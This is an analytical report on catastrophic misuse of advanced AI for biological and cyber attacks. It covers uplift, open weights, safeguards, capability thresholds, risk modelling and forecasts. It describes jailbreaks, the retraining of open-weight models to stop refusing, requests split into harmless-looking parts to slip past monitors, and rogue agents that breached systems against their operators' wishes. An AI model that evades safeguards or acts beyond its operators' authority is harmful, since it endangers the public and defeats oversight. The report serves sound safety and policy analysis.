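# Catastrophic misuse of advanced AI: how far the risk depends on capabilities, safeguards and society's preparedness

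## What catastrophic misuse is and what its risk consists of

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of AI systems to cause mass death or damage on a comparable scale. Most of the worry is about biological attacks and cyberattacks. In a biological attack, someone makes and releases a pathogen or toxin with advice from AI. In a cyberattack, someone breaks into the computers that run hospitals, banks or power grids, and AI finds a way in or carries out the break-in. There is little history to learn from, so researchers have to assess the risk by studying its parts: what the models can do, who can access them, and how well societies cope with an attack. Researchers disagree about which part matters most, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "matters most", so it helps to examine each part before judging between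 their views.

### Misuse, accidents and AI acting on its own

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish harmful human use of AI from organisational failure and from autonomous misalignment, in which a system pursues ends that its makers never intended. They point out that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, so the usual fixes for unreliable software do not help against it. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is also more useful to an attacker.

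Harm from AI counts as misuse only if a person set out to cause it, and many incidents in 2026 do not qualify. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with the computer scientist Stephen Casper, opens with the rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, and these break-ins were not misuse because the agents acted outside their operators' wishes. They are still evidence about misuse, because an agent that can break in unasked can presumably do so when asked. If a person asks an agent to break in and then leaves it to work alone, that is still misuse.

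Any threshold for catastrophic harm is a choice. The State of California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the largest models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Serious injuries count toward the 50, although people often shorten the threshold to "50 deaths". A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft gives the number as more than 100 people. Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center adopted the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds for their own study of AI-enabled terrorism. A threshold this low is fine in a law about who must report what, but it is poor for comparing risks, because one large bomb can pass it and a pandemic could pass it a hundred-thousandfold.

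The rest of the Californian definition fits misuse less well. It includes models that evade their developers' control, which is a different problem. It also covers a cyberattack only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would seem to exclude a hacker who directed every step of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, although that is plainly misuse. The law more usefully excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

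### Uplift, access and the two kinds of defence

Those exclusions are based on the idea of uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with AI than with other available means, such as the internet. To measure uplift, researchers give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do at the same task (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). For legal and safety reasons, the task is usually a harmless stand-in, such as growing a low-risk bacterium.

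How much uplift a model gives depends on what it is compared with. A model that turns a scattered literature into advice for a particular user may give large uplift compared with the internet, but very little compared with the most recent model that anyone could download. A regulator using the second comparison could approve one release after another. Bengio and colleagues warn that such small steps can compound. Five releases that each raised an attacker's chances by 60 per cent would together raise them about tenfold.

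Whether an attacker gets the help depends first on how the developer has released the model. People can reach a closed model only through its provider's service, where the provider can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and cut users off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor the model or take it back. Bengio and colleagues describe several steps between these extremes, from a chat application through programmed access to paid access for further training, but only publishing the weights is irreversible.

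Safeguards are the measures a developer or provider uses to stop a model's abilities from being used for harm. They include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. They also include access controls, such as identity checks, which determine who may use a model. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Researchers have got past filters simply by claiming a legitimate scientific purpose. Casper thinks that a developer who uses all these safeguards on a closed model can make it very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so. An attacker needs no jailbreak for a model with open weights, because the model can be retrained to stop refusing. Casper estimates that this costs a few thousand dollars at most, and he says that a search with the right keywords on Hugging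 Face, the largest site for sharing models, finds some 15,000 models that other people have already retrained in this way.

Countermeasures work outside the AI system. Software firms patch flaws, DNA synthesis companies screen orders, health agencies watch for unusual outbreaks, and laboratories develop vaccines. These measures would exist without language models, and they also stop attackers who have never used one. They are part of what Bengio and colleagues call resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm.

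### An attack from intent to response

A catastrophic attack, such as a deliberately started epidemic, requires people who intend to carry it out, and AI affects that intent mostly indirectly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the main terrorist uses of AI, because it makes persuasive material so cheap to produce. More recruits could mean more attempts, though the study expects the overall effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Intent also includes the choice of attack. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* recalls that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Given that preference, a group that could build a bomb may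 never seriously consider a virus. The same paper finds limited evidence that AI has significantly enhanced what terrorists can do.

Next, the group needs useful AI help. The model must be capable enough, it must comply with the group's requests or have had its refusals removed, and someone in the group must know what to ask and be able to recognise a wrong answer. Safeguards make this help harder to get, but they hardly hinder a group that runs a capable open-weight model on its own machine.

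AI changes the planning stage most. Models can gather and explain information that a novice would take months to find, and they can tailor it to the equipment available. AI helps less with obtaining materials. A model can advise on suppliers and rules, but the group still has to obtain regulated items from firms and people who may ask questions. Screening of DNA orders applies at this stage.

The next step is execution, meaning the laboratory work, and the evidence on it is the hardest to interpret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes technical execution as often the primary barrier in the build phase of a biological attack, and reports that experts expect AI support in that phase to help both novices and skilled people significantly. Bengio and colleagues find that models can supply some of the practical know-how that people usually acquire only in a laboratory.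 They also report that other experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. A model can talk someone through a procedure but cannot carry it out for them, at least while the group has no automated laboratory. The later discussion of biological evidence covers the results of trials with real participants.

Who the attackers are matters as much as the stage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting, and are still held back by their limited expertise and by the physical work. An organised group can pool its members' skills to turn the same information into an operation. Insiders, such as laboratory staff with legitimate access, can get round authorisation and monitoring, which weakens any safeguard in the model. States may gain the least in relative terms because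 they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement added to specialist staff and advanced facilities could matter more in absolute terms than a large improvement for someone working in a garage.

Once the pathogen is released, its spread depends on its biology, how people mix and how many of them are immune. AI has little influence on these factors at that point. It could matter earlier, if somebody used a biological design tool to make the pathogen more dangerous, but the public evidence for this is thin: the first virus whose whole genome was designed by an AI system infects bacteria, not people. The last stage is the response, which depends on how soon hospitals notice the outbreak, how fast someone can make a vaccine and who gets it. AI may help defenders at this stage by speeding up detection and drug research.

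A cyberattack involves the same stages, except that it requires almost no materials. It is carried out on computers, where AI agents can do the work themselves. Casper judges that models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are already far better than humans at persistent attacks and at finding flaws in software. AI can therefore help with nearly every stage of a cyberattack, whereas in biology it helps most with the stages that involve information. Defenders are also better placed than they are in biology, because they can use AI to find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers do, and they can restore a ruined database from a backup.

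### Capabilities are sources of risk

All this supports a conclusion from a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that model capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Harm requires a capable model, a person who behaves in a certain way and a target with a weakness, and a test score measures only the model. They argue that a score can show that an ability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Many of the rules that developers have set for themselves nonetheless rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. On this view, such a threshold is a reason to examine the risk more closely, but it cannot replace an estimate of that risk.

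The argument is right but easy to overextend, because a source of risk can still be the thing to worry about most. If the people and the weak targets have been there for decades, a new capability may be the only thing missing. Jackson and colleagues themselves note that steady improvement in the models can suddenly change the odds.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage, given that every earlier stage has succeeded. If, to use invented numbers, planning succeeds half the time, acquiring materials one time in ten, and execution four times in a thousand, the overall chance is 0.0002, or one success in 5,000 attempts. If AI made the planning perfect, the chance would only double, to 0.0004, because planning was never the main obstacle. If AI also raised the probability of successful execution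 from 0.004 to 0.02, the overall chance would reach 0.002, ten times the original. A moderate improvement at the most difficult stage can therefore increase the risk more than an enormous improvement in AI's ability to help with the information stages.

### A simple model of the risk

For a whole society over a year, the pieces fit into one line:

expected successful attacks a year = N × d × [a × s1 + (1 − a) × s0]

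N is the number of attempts, and a is the share of attackers who get useful AI help. If countermeasures did nothing, those attackers would succeed at rate s1 and the others at rate s0. The bracket is the average of these success rates across all attackers, and d is the share of attacks that countermeasures fail to stop.

These numbers are again invented and are not estimates. Suppose there are ten attempts a year (N = 10), s0 is 0.0002 and s1 is 0.002, as in the staged example, and countermeasures stop nothing (d = 1).

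| Share of attackers with useful AI help (a) | Expected successes a year, s1 = 0.002 | Expected successes a year, s1 = 0.004 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 0.0029 | 0.0039 | 34% |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | none |

If half of all attackers get help from AI, the model gives 0.011 successes a year, or about one in 90 years. If access controls cut that share to one in twenty, it gives 0.0029, or about one in 345 years. Tighter access controls also reduce the effect of greater AI capability. Doubling an assisted attacker's chance of success, s1, from 0.002 to 0.004 nearly doubles the risk when half of attackers get help, but raises it by a third when one in twenty do.

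Access controls also cannot reduce the risk below its level before AI. The bracket can be rewritten as s0 + a × (s1 − s0), where a multiplies only the risk that AI has added, so perfect controls would lower the figure in the example to 0.002. Countermeasures reduce the whole risk, including the part that existed before AI. If they stopped half of all attacks, the figure would fall from 0.011 to 0.0055 with loose access, and from 0.002 to 0.001 with no AI help.

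Four things are missing from this model, and they do not all push the same way.

This measure counts successful attacks but ignores how much harm each one does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also multiplies by the expected harm per successful attack. This is necessary for biology, because a vaccine that arrives in time greatly reduces deaths without changing the number of attacks. Much of the benefit of resilience comes from reducing the harm per attack.

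N stays fixed, although AI might raise it. Jackson and colleagues report that researchers who model AI-enabled cyberattacks look for uplift in the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the harm caused. For cybercrime, the extra attempts could well account for most of the added risk.

The terms depend on one another, although most current risk models treat them as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call rarely justified. People who get past strict access controls are unlikely to be of average ability. Suppose the one in twenty who still get help are the most able, with a success rate of 0.01. The tight-access figure is then 0.0069 instead of 0.0029, and the controls cut the risk by 37 per cent rather than the 74 per cent given by the simple sum. Strict controls can also keep AI tools from the people who patch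 software and develop vaccines, so lowering a can raise d.

Finally, s0 is getting harder to measure. As AI spreads through ordinary software and research, attacks made without it become rare, and soon there will be no clean baseline for comparison.

### Three meanings of "depends mainly on"

With the model in hand, the claim that the risk "depends mainly on" one thing turns out to have at least three readings.

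It may be a claim about the upper limit. If every attacker had AI help and nothing stopped any of them, the expected number would be N × s1, or 0.02 in the example. Safeguards and countermeasures can only lower that number. For a given number of attempts, capability therefore sets the maximum risk, and a model that could help nobody would add no risk however freely people shared it. The actual risk may be far lower than the maximum.

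The claim may instead be about variation, that is, why the risk is higher in one year, or with one model, than with another. In the table, moving access from tight to loose multiplies the risk about four- or fivefold, while doubling s1 never quite doubles it, so access explains most of the difference. This result depends on the ranges chosen. If s1 had ranged from 0.0002 to 0.02, the same formula with loose access would have given risks from 0.002 to 0.101, a fiftyfold spread, and capability would have explained far more of the difference than access. Settling the question requires evidence on how much each term varies, which the form of the equation doesn't provide.

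The claim may also be about which factor a government should change to reduce the risk most for the money it spends. The answer can differ from those given by the other two readings. If every country had equally poor disease surveillance, surveillance would explain none of the variation between them, but improving it might still be the most cost-effective option. Similarly, capability could set the upper limit on the risk and yet be nearly impossible for any one government to hold back.

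Much of the argument between the three camps mixes these readings. People who point to capabilities usually mean the ceiling. People who stress safeguards tend to mean the difference between two equally capable models, one behind a guarded service and one free to download. People who argue for resilience are very often arguing about where the next pound or dollar should go. All of them could be right about the same set of numbers. They disagree about the numbers themselves, namely how fast s1 is rising, how long a can be kept low once comparable models are free to download, and whether d can fall far enough before then.

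## The view that capabilities drive the risk

People who think that capabilities drive the risk argue that every gain in what models can do increases the maximum harm an attacker might do with one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for this view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because they think comparisons with electricity or the printing press leave out the danger.

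### From expert help to catastrophe

The argument needs four premises:

1. Capable models put expert help within reach of many more people.
2. Some of those people will attack.
3. A single success can be catastrophic.
4. Defences have to hold everywhere, while an attacker needs only one gap.

If all four are true, the risk depends mainly on how capable the models are and how far that capability has spread.

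To support the claim about expert help, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made the nerve agent sarin with limited expertise and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They think a similar group with AI advice could do far worse. They also cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and think only a state or very skilled operatives could have produced it. They report that some advanced models without biological safeguards already outscore experts on many virology tests. Doing well on a test is different from doing laboratory work, but the claim depends only on good advice improving some people's chances of success.

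Much of the argument depends on the assumption that some people will attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the skills for a certain attack and that one person in 100,000 would try it in a given year. The world would see one attempt a decade. If AI gave the same skills to ten million people, and the same share of them were willing, there would be a hundred attempts a year, even though nobody had become more malicious. But the share might not stay the same. It could be lower among people who gain the skills from AI, because terrorists prefer familiar weapons. It could also be higher, because trained scientists work under supervision and have careers to lose.

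The claim that one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe is stronger for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. Pathogens copy themselves, so a small release can spread across the world. The Black Death killed about half of Europe's population, and nobody had engineered it. A cyberattack on a power grid could destroy transformers that take years to replace, but the damage would mostly be limited to systems with the exploited flaw and the people who rely on them.

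Hendrycks and colleagues point out that cures take far longer to develop than an engineered pathogen takes to spread. Operators of power and water systems can be slow to defend them too, often leaving software unpatched for years because the system can't stop running or the firm that wrote the software no longer exists. The defender has to close every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is better protected. They don't consider that an attacker must get through every stage, from planning to release, which may give the defender an advantage, since blocking any one stage stops the attack.

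Hendrycks and colleagues propose a rule for when to release a technology. If it favours defenders, it should be spread widely. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, whether to release it is debatable. If it favours attackers and the harm can grow without limit, it should be restricted. They put AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure in this last category.

### Keeping the capability out of most hands

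Hendrycks and colleagues hold this view but don't propose to stop models improving. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and because no state could verify that its rivals had stopped. Instead, they accept that the capability will exist and propose nonproliferation to try to keep it from terrorists and small rogue states. They argue that threats of retaliation or sabotage may restrain a great power, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so governments have to limit what those actors can do.

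The policy has three parts. One is compute security, which means knowing where the most advanced AI chips are and preventing smuggling ("compute" means computing power). Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used on a model and its scores on standard tests, and they want governments to treat the chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies each chip and its recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. Manufacturers could also update the chips' built-in software so that each chip estimates its location by measuring signal delays from known landmarks, and shuts down if it is in a country where it isn't allowed.

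Information security protects model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to withstand well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they think that keeping out a superpower's spies would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. In their view, publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because the weights would then be permanently available to everyone. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

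The remaining pillar, AI security, covers the safeguards on models that the public can use, such as refusals, filters and identity checks. Governments would test these safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly liable if someone used its model to cause serious harm. The other two pillars control who can obtain a capability, while AI security controls what people can do with it once they have access. None of the three reduces the capability itself. The later section on restricted access discusses how long the chip and weight controls can work as copying a capability gets cheaper.

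Restrictions like these also hinder legitimate uses, and in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell consider when they are justified. They divide misuse into three stages: someone gains a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Earlier interventions tend to be less precise. A developer who stops a model from writing anything about violence will block some threats, but will also hinder novelists and literary critics. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to intervene later where that works. They think restrictions on capabilities are most warranted when some or all of these conditions hold: the possible harm is very large compared with the benefits, other measures do little by themselves, and the restriction can be aimed at the dangerous use.

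Help with making a pandemic pathogen plausibly meets all three conditions, since few people have a legitimate need for it and a vaccine may come too late. Finding software flaws is a harder case because the harm can be large, but defenders need the same ability. The value of restricting it therefore depends almost entirely on how well the restriction separates defenders from attackers.

### Abilities that nobody foresaw

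Anderljung and Hazell's conditions are easiest to apply when someone already knows which capability is dangerous. The journalist Derek Thompson worries about dangerous capabilities that nobody has thought of. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he admires the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put forward in 2025. They compare AI to electricity, the car and the internet, all of which brought disorder at first and rules later. Thompson accepts that the economy so far fits this picture, with average growth and unemployment under 5 per cent. But cars, he writes, changed the world and yet "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", and he asks what would follow if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong and models began to build better models.

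Kapoor and Narayanan report the rest of Thompson's argument in a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, he holds that every general-purpose technology brings risks that past patterns do not predict, and that AI is stranger still because some of its risks emerge without even its developers knowing of them beforehand. He concludes that AI is abnormal, and that a government that sees it this way has grounds for extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan note that he mostly implies his support for such rules and leaves their content vague. They think resilience would achieve more at a lower cost.

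In an interview, Thompson took the same thought further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared exporting advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson pointed out that American law does not let private companies build nuclear weapons, and asked why they should build AI at all.

AI models may develop abilities nobody foresaw, which is a good reason to distrust any fixed list of dangerous ones. It is a weaker reason to ban a particular product, because regulators can't know in advance which products will have those abilities. The argument supports testing models before release for more than the expected dangers, and giving governments the power to act quickly when a new danger appears. It would support much more if AI were about to improve itself. The AI Futures Project forecasts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that this will begin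 within two to ten years and make today's limits irrelevant, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect much slower progress.

### How capability thresholds work

Developers routinely test models for dangerous capabilities, compare the results with written thresholds, and add safeguards if a model has crossed one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out this process in detail.

OpenAI first decides which abilities to track. To qualify, an ability must be measurable and offer a plausible route to severe harm that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The company then describes what a model must be able to do to count as High or Critical.

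| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | Significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process through connected equipment |
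| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| What it triggers | Safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security during development | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified them |

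OpenAI staff try to elicit a model's full capabilities during development and again before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards the model needs, and OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, accept or reject the recommendation.

Cyber abilities have climbed these levels quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's August 2025 model scored 27 per cent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises, and its November model scored 76 per cent. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) applies the High level to all three GPT-5.6 models, in cyber as well as in biology and chemistry.

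OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and described the evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Since the test material might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

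The latest determination, from 5 November, concerns GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI made to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI also says the model helped write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. Only a small group of vetted customers can use it so far. The figures are OpenAI's own, although Mozilla has begun to release fixes.

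### What forecasters expect from faster progress

None of this shows how much more likely a catastrophe becomes as models improve, and the best available estimates of that are opinions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the results of a survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel answered questions about a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. They estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years.

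| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The fivefold difference by 2100 may be weaker support than it looks for the view that capabilities drive the risk, because the question covers far more than misuse, including accidents and systems that escape human control. When the panel considered a much smaller disaster, of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, members most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as causes. They named deliberate weaponisation by people and transport accidents less often.

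Optimists and pessimists among the forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. If they are right, part of the fivefold increase comes from defences falling behind, and a society that adapted faster could avoid some of it. The panel didn't estimate how large that part is.

The same survey includes a question closer to deliberate misuse, although not on a catastrophic scale. The median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid. Cybercrime and pandemics may well respond differently to AI capabilities, so the ratio for one can't be used to estimate the ratio for the other.

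### A dangerous model behind safeguards

Thresholds are the most practical form of the capability view, but they also show where it is incomplete. They are based on what a model can do in a test, with the tools and permissions that the testers chose. OpenAI's published results for Astra, for example, come from a version with special access for security work, which most customers do not get. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call the methods for anticipating misuse immature, because the abilities of advanced models depend on context, prompting, connected tools and the other systems around them. Tests can understate the danger if a criminal finds a better way to use a model than the testers did, or overstate it if the criminal lacks the skill to come close to the tested performance. OpenAI also plans for the possibility that a model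 performs worse in tests than in real use.

A bigger problem for this view is that a developer may release a model after it crosses the capability threshold, which would make no sense if capability alone governed the risk. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released it on 3 September. The company followed its own rules. It had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, it restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it concluded that the remaining risk was low enough. OpenAI therefore uses capability to decide when precautions are needed, and the strength of those precautions to decide whether to release.

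It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the precautions were strong enough, and OpenAI, which makes that decision, also wants to sell the model. In OpenAI's tests with known kinds of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 rules, criticises them for leaving it very unclear how much assurance is enough.

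People who stress capabilities reply, with good reason, that safeguards leave a model's abilities intact and can fail for everyone at once. Suppose, in the previous section's invented example, that a jailbreak spreads overnight and raises the share of attackers with useful AI help from one in twenty to one in two. If assisted attackers succeed with probability 0.002, expected successes rise from 0.0029 a year to 0.011. If the model is so capable that they succeed with probability 0.02, the same jailbreak raises expected successes from 0.012 a year to 0.101. The jailbreak therefore adds eleven times as much risk with the more capable model.

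Hendrycks and colleagues answer that several layers of safeguards can make up for one another's weaknesses. This works when the layers fail for different reasons. It works much less well if a model's weights are stolen, because the provider can't control stolen weights any more than published ones.

The United States government has already treated one reported safeguard failure as an emergency. On 12 June 2026 it suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *AI #173*, Zvi's commentary on AI news, describes the effect as a shutdown of both models and reports that the administration gave a jailbreak of Fable as its reason. Amodei had seen no need to withdraw the model. Fable was no more capable than it had been at release, but officials had lost confidence in its safeguards.

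## The view that safeguards and access controls decide the outcome

A model's dangerous knowledge does harm only when someone with bad intentions gets it. People who think safeguards matter most accept that a model's capability limits how much it could help an attacker. But they argue that two equally capable models can carry very different risks, because one may refuse to help the attacker and the other may not.

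Comparing ordinary models with copies stripped of their safety training comes close to a clean test of this view. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, included two such copies, both altered by outsiders, in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. One complied with 89 per cent of the harmful requests and the other with all of them, whereas the pilot's 27 models together refused 57 per cent outright. Removing safety training adds no new knowledge and can make a model less competent, so any added danger comes from the model refusing less.

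Another argument for this view is that safeguards are easier to change than capabilities. A model that understands chemistry well enough to help a chemist will understand explosives too, and a developer can't easily have one without the other. But the developer can test and repair safeguards between releases.

### The layers between a model and an attacker

Developers use several safeguards together. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by Isabella Duan and colleagues, covers five practices. Developers filter the training data and then train the model further to behave safely, and both steps change the model itself. They test the model before release and use the results to help decide how to release it and which safeguards it needs. After release, they monitor how people use it and control who has access.

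The first safeguard is filtering, in which the developer removes documents that teach dangerous skills before training begins. Casper recommends removing much of the research on biohazards. *Position* (2026) explains that filtering is attractive because a model can't produce information that its training data lacked unless somebody supplies it later, through further training or in the conversation. The paper also warns that censors could use the same controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports emerging research that built strong safeguards into models through work on their training data. Filtering is especially valuable for open-weight models, because the gaps in a model's knowledge remain when someone downloads the weights.

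Filtering training data is hard to do well. Ziosi and colleagues note that filters make mistakes, that web text comes in many languages, and that filtering can lower the quality of the remaining data. Experiments with filtering are also expensive and slow to show results. An attacker who already has the papers that were filtered out can give them to the model, and a model with web access may find them itself. Filtering probably does less against cyberattacks, because skill at finding software flaws comes from ordinary programming ability, which no developer wants to remove.

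Next, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. According to Casper, the best current methods use over a million hours of chip time to find weaknesses and train against them. The results vary widely, even among models from one company. A Romanian report by Mediafax describes tests that NBC News ran on OpenAI's models in October 2025. A known jailbreak failed in all 20 attempts on GPT-5, then the company's flagship, but worked almost half the time on two smaller models and 97 per cent of the time on two open-weight ones.

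Refusals are fragile because the model has to infer a stranger's intentions from text. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the stated purpose of the same request changed from harmful to legitimate. In another 15 per cent of all responses, the model first refused and then supplied the full content.

Classifiers are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out, so they don't depend on the model's own judgement. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes using one classifier to block harmful requests and a second to examine each remaining request together with its answer. The second can catch a plainly dangerous answer even if the question sounded innocent. Casper says that very few harmful actions escape good monitors that follow whole conversations as well as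 single messages.

Misuse is harder for monitors to detect when each request is harmless on its own and only the combination is dangerous. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich describes her interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram. They said the group had used major AI systems since 2023 to study failed attacks, work out new tactics and make its bombs deadlier. Some of the questions looked innocent, such as how to jump a motorcycle across a trench. This misuse has not yet reached catastrophic scale, but it went on for years on systems that had safeguards.

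Providers can also watch an account over weeks or months, and warn, suspend or ban a user who keeps making suspicious requests. There is evidence that this catches people. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* discusses a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described attempted misuse, including several cases involving researchers whose biological work could have been used for good or harm. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it described, and passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. But a list of the attempts a company caught can't show how many it missed, and in biology it is often unclear whether an attempt was malicious.

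Banning a user achieves little if they can immediately open a new account, so some providers check identities. Trusted-user programmes use the same checks to give some people more help than the public gets. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, has graduated tiers that let legitimate security experts use more capable and more permissive models. These programmes fail if a vetted user turns out to be malicious or loses control of an account. They can also fail by excluding hospitals, school districts and water utilities, which need defensive tools but may be poorly placed to apply for them. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI plans a separate distribution channel for such operators, and identifies the intermediaries as another risk.

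Finally, a developer can release a model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Fewer people can then look for weaknesses in the safeguards. The developer knows who they are and has time to fix the weaknesses they find before more people get access. The protection lasts until somebody steals the weights or releases an equally capable model with fewer restrictions.

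### When the layers multiply

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering defence in depth. It helps less if the layers fail on the same requests.

Suppose that refusals, an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same request 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or one time in 1,000. Now suppose that 5 per cent of harmful requests use a disguise that fools all three layers, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer can still miss 10 per cent when tested alone, but about 5 per cent of harmful requests now get through all three, roughly fifty times as many as before. A developer that tested the layers separately and multiplied their miss rates would still calculate one in 1,000.

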